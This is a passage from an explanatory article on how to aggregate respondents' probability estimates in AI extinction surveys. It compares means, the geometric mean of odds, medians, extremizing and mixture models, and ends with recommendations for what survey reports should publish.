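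If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, the geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether we pool the estimates before or after the update. Suppose one person says 1% and another 10%, and both then learn something that multiplies their odds by ten. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 25% in either order. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 37% if we pool first and 31% if they update first.

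Defenders of the mean can answer that the news should also change how much we trust each person. Someone who said 10% had more reason to expect this evidence than someone who said 1%, so their answer should now get more weight. With the weights adjusted by Bayes' rule, the mean is 37% whether we average before or after updating on the news.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the fullest case for the mean. If one of several experts has taken all the evidence into account, the others add nothing useful, and we can't tell which one that is, the right probability is the plain average of their answers. If each of the ten people in the sample is equally likely to be the one who is right, the chance of catastrophe is 9.2%. The mean keeps the possibility that the person who said 50% is correct, which the geometric mean of odds mostly discards.

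The choice of average matters most when someone has to act on the result. If one adviser puts the probability of human extinction at 10% and another puts it at one in a billion, the mean implies an expected loss of 400 million lives, while the geometric mean of odds implies about 84,000. A government that used the lower figure would be acting as if the adviser who said 10% were almost certainly wrong, and it may have no grounds for that.

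Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should. In an example from the post, three experts judge three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every event should get a third, but averaging the log odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A commenter suggested scaling the results up so that they total 100%. The author replied that the pooled probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two. This is a drawback for a survey that asks about AI, nuclear war and pandemics separately.

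A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion may know less than one who says 5%. Supporters of log odds often assume that an extreme answer reflects strong evidence, because a careful person wouldn't give one without a good reason. The post's counterexample is a coin that someone will flip 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence a chance of about 1 in a million, and another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert is claiming special knowledge, even though 10% looks more moderate.

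In the comments, one reader gave a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. A reply described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work out how rarely such a sequence would occur by chance, but the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Someone who saw only the ten numbers could not tell this case from the lottery.

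Evidence from ordinary forecasting favors averaging log odds over averaging probabilities. Several commenters pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the median and the average log odds have both beaten the average probability on yes-or-no questions. One of them also simulated experts who watch the same stream of news but stop at different times. Averaging log odds did better there too, because the experts who had seen the most news tended to give the most extreme answers. Both results support using log odds for competent forecasters, but they are weak evidence for doing so in an extinction survey, where an extreme answer may come from someone who picked the smallest number they could think of.

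The median is the safest of these figures for describing what respondents typically believe, provided that rounding hasn't distorted the middle of the distribution. There is a good case for using the mean in a decision about catastrophe, but only after researchers have dealt with careless answers.

### Breaking the risk into steps

Some estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps, such as building a dangerous system, failing to control it and failing to recover. An analyst with answers from many people can multiply each person's own answers together, or multiply one person's answer about the first step by another's about the second. This choice can change the result a lot.

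Suppose Anna gives each of three steps a 10% chance and Ben gives each a 90% chance. Anna's overall probability is 0.1%, Ben's is 73%, and their mean is 36.5%. If the analyst draws each step at random from either person, there are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps taken from Ben | Number of combinations | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
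| 3 | 1 | 73% |

Half of the combinations are below 1%, and the mean of all of them is only 12.5%. An analyst could report that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 1%, even though one of the two people puts it at 73%.

Mixing makes sense if the answers about different steps are independent, so that Ben's pessimism about the first step doesn't affect his view of the second. It also prevents one badly judged step from spoiling a person's whole estimate. But people who expect AI to be hard to control may also expect recovery to be hard, for the same reasons. Mixing then produces combinations that nobody believes, most of them lower than the average of the original estimates. An analyst can check for this by multiplying each person's own answers together and comparing the results with the mixed ones.

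### Pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%

*Extremizing* means making a pooled forecast more extreme than the average of the individual ones. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

There are two reasons to push an average probability away from the middle of the scale. First, random error near the ends of the scale pulls averages toward the middle, and a correction has to undo this. Second, people know different things. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, quote an argument by Jonathan Baron and co-authors that if forecasters with different information all say 60%, anyone who had all of that information could be much more confident.

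Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that averages and medians reduce measurement error but don't combine different people's evidence. If several people independently say 90%, the average is 90%, even if each has a different good reason for that estimate.

How far the combined figure should move from the average answer depends on how much evidence people share, which can't be inferred from their answers. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin, flips it and gets heads, so an observer should put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If two observers saw the same flip, their combined answer should still be 2/3, but if they saw different flips it should be 4/5. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) has a similar example with a coin whose bias could be anything. Two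 people who each see a different flip land heads both put the chance of heads at 2/3, but their combined answer should be 3/4. Two answers of 2/3 can therefore correctly combine to 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on the possible coins and whether the people saw the same flip.

Extremizing can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so combining their evidence should raise the estimate, but a rule that pushes every forecast away from 50% would lower it. Lichtendahl and his co-authors therefore measure extremizing from the base rate, the probability that everyone would have given before seeing any particular evidence.

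For small probabilities this makes an enormous difference. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both say 1%. What they jointly justify depends on where they started:

| Shared starting point | Each expert's answer | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

The experts found evidence against a catastrophe in the first two rows and for one in the last, where their combined evidence justifies more concern than either expert expressed. Nobody knows the right starting probability for human extinction from AI, so it isn't clear whether a pooled answer of 1% should be adjusted up or down.

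Researchers usually choose the power that would have worked best on past questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) proposed a formula with one adjustable number and applied it to forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. Fitting only one number limits the risk of *overfitting*, which means matching chance patterns in the past data that won't recur.

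But a power that suits ordinary questions can badly distort a probability near 1%. The power of 2 that turns 70% into 84% also turns the sample's 1.4% into 0.02%, or about 1 in 4,800. A few dozen questions can't show whether such a change is right, just as they can't test a forecaster's small probabilities. Lichtendahl and his colleagues could test their methods on loan defaults and defective used cars because those have plenty of known outcomes, but there are none for extinction.

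They also found that shared information reduces the need for extremizing and can call for *anti-extremizing*, which makes the pooled forecast less extreme than the average. AI researchers read many of the same papers and have often seen the same published estimates. Treating a thousand of their answers as independent evidence would be a serious mistake, so the pooled figures from extinction surveys are better left unadjusted.

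### Models that estimate the noise

The rules so far treat every answer alike. A *mixture model* instead supposes that respondents belong to different groups, such as random clickers, people who round and people who answer exactly, and estimates the size of each group along with the beliefs. Its basic equation is

share who give an answer = *c* × (share of careless people who give it) + (1 − *c*) × (share of careful people who give it)

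where *c* is the careless share. The second part depends on what careful people believe and how they round. The analyst tries different values for all of these and looks for the combination that best fits the data.

Suppose respondents use a slider with whole numbers from 0 to 100, and 3% of them choose a number from 11 to 89 that isn't a multiple of 5, such as 37 or 62. There are 64 such numbers out of 101, so a random clicker chooses one about 63% of the time. Even if all these answers came from random clickers, only about 5% of respondents (0.03 / 0.63) would be clicking at random.

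The model can then be used to estimate the probability that a given answer is careless. If 5% of respondents click at random and only 0.02% of careful people would answer exactly 37%, someone who gives that answer has about a 72% chance of being careless. If 5% of careful people would answer 50%, the chance for someone who gives that answer is only about 1%. The analyst can weight answers by these probabilities instead of deleting any, so the 37% counts about a quarter as much as a careful answer and the 50% counts almost fully.

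This works only if the assumptions about careless people are right. Someone who types an answer without thinking will probably type 10 or 50, not 37, and will look like a careful person who rounds. To tell the two apart, the model also needs data from attention checks or repeated questions.

Rounding is harder to resolve. The interval method used by Giustinelli and her colleagues gives only a range for each person's belief, while a mixture model also needs a probability for each value in that range. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people for the chance of extinction, and 400 answer below 5%, 300 answer exactly 5% and 300 answer higher. The survey also asks for the chance of a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row, and 180 of the 300 who answered 5% give the same answer again. Those 180 people's beliefs about extinction could therefore be far below 5%.

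The median stays at 5% if the analyst assumes that these 180 people believe about 5%, but it falls below 5% if they are assumed to think like the 400 who gave lower answers. The survey data can't show which assumption is right, because these 180 people don't report small probabilities.

Analysts can also weight people by their past accuracy. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that work on any set of forecasts, such as simple averaging, from customized ones that require data on past performance. Most respondents to extinction surveys have no such data.

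No model or pooling rule can remove an error that all respondents share. Suppose that being asked for a percentage multiplies everyone's odds by 53, as in the earlier example of a format effect. If the ten answers in the sample came from such a survey, the figures would compare as follows:

| Rule | Reported answers | Actual beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.2% | 0.28% |
| Median | 3% | 0.06% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.03% |

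All three reported figures are far too high, but you cannot tell this from the ten answers. A mixture model would fit those answers equally well with or without the shared error.

### What a survey should publish

Since no single figure suits every purpose, a survey report should let readers calculate their own. The most useful item is the full distribution on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary chart from 0% to 100%, seven of the ten answers in the sample would crowd together at or below 5%. Grouping them by orders of magnitude shows much more:

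| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| Above 0% but below 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1% to below 1% | 3 |
| 1% to below 10% | 3 |
| 10% or more | 3 |

These ten people have no typical answer, which a headline of "3%" or "9%" would hide.

Zeros need their own row because a logarithmic scale cannot show them. The report should state how many there were and how the analysts treated them, especially if it includes a geometric mean of odds. It should do the same for answers of 100%.

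If a survey used several formats or wordings, readers need separate results for each. Pooling answers given as percentages with answers given as "1 in X" would produce a figure that depends mostly on how many people received each version.

Finally, the report should give the results with and without the suspect answers, the rule for removing them, and the number of people affected. Releasing the anonymized answers and the code lets outsiders try other rules. AI Impacts did this for the 2023 ESPAI, adding open-source code in December 2024 when it published a reanalysis. Readers can therefore recalculate the mean of 16.2% without the answers they doubt.
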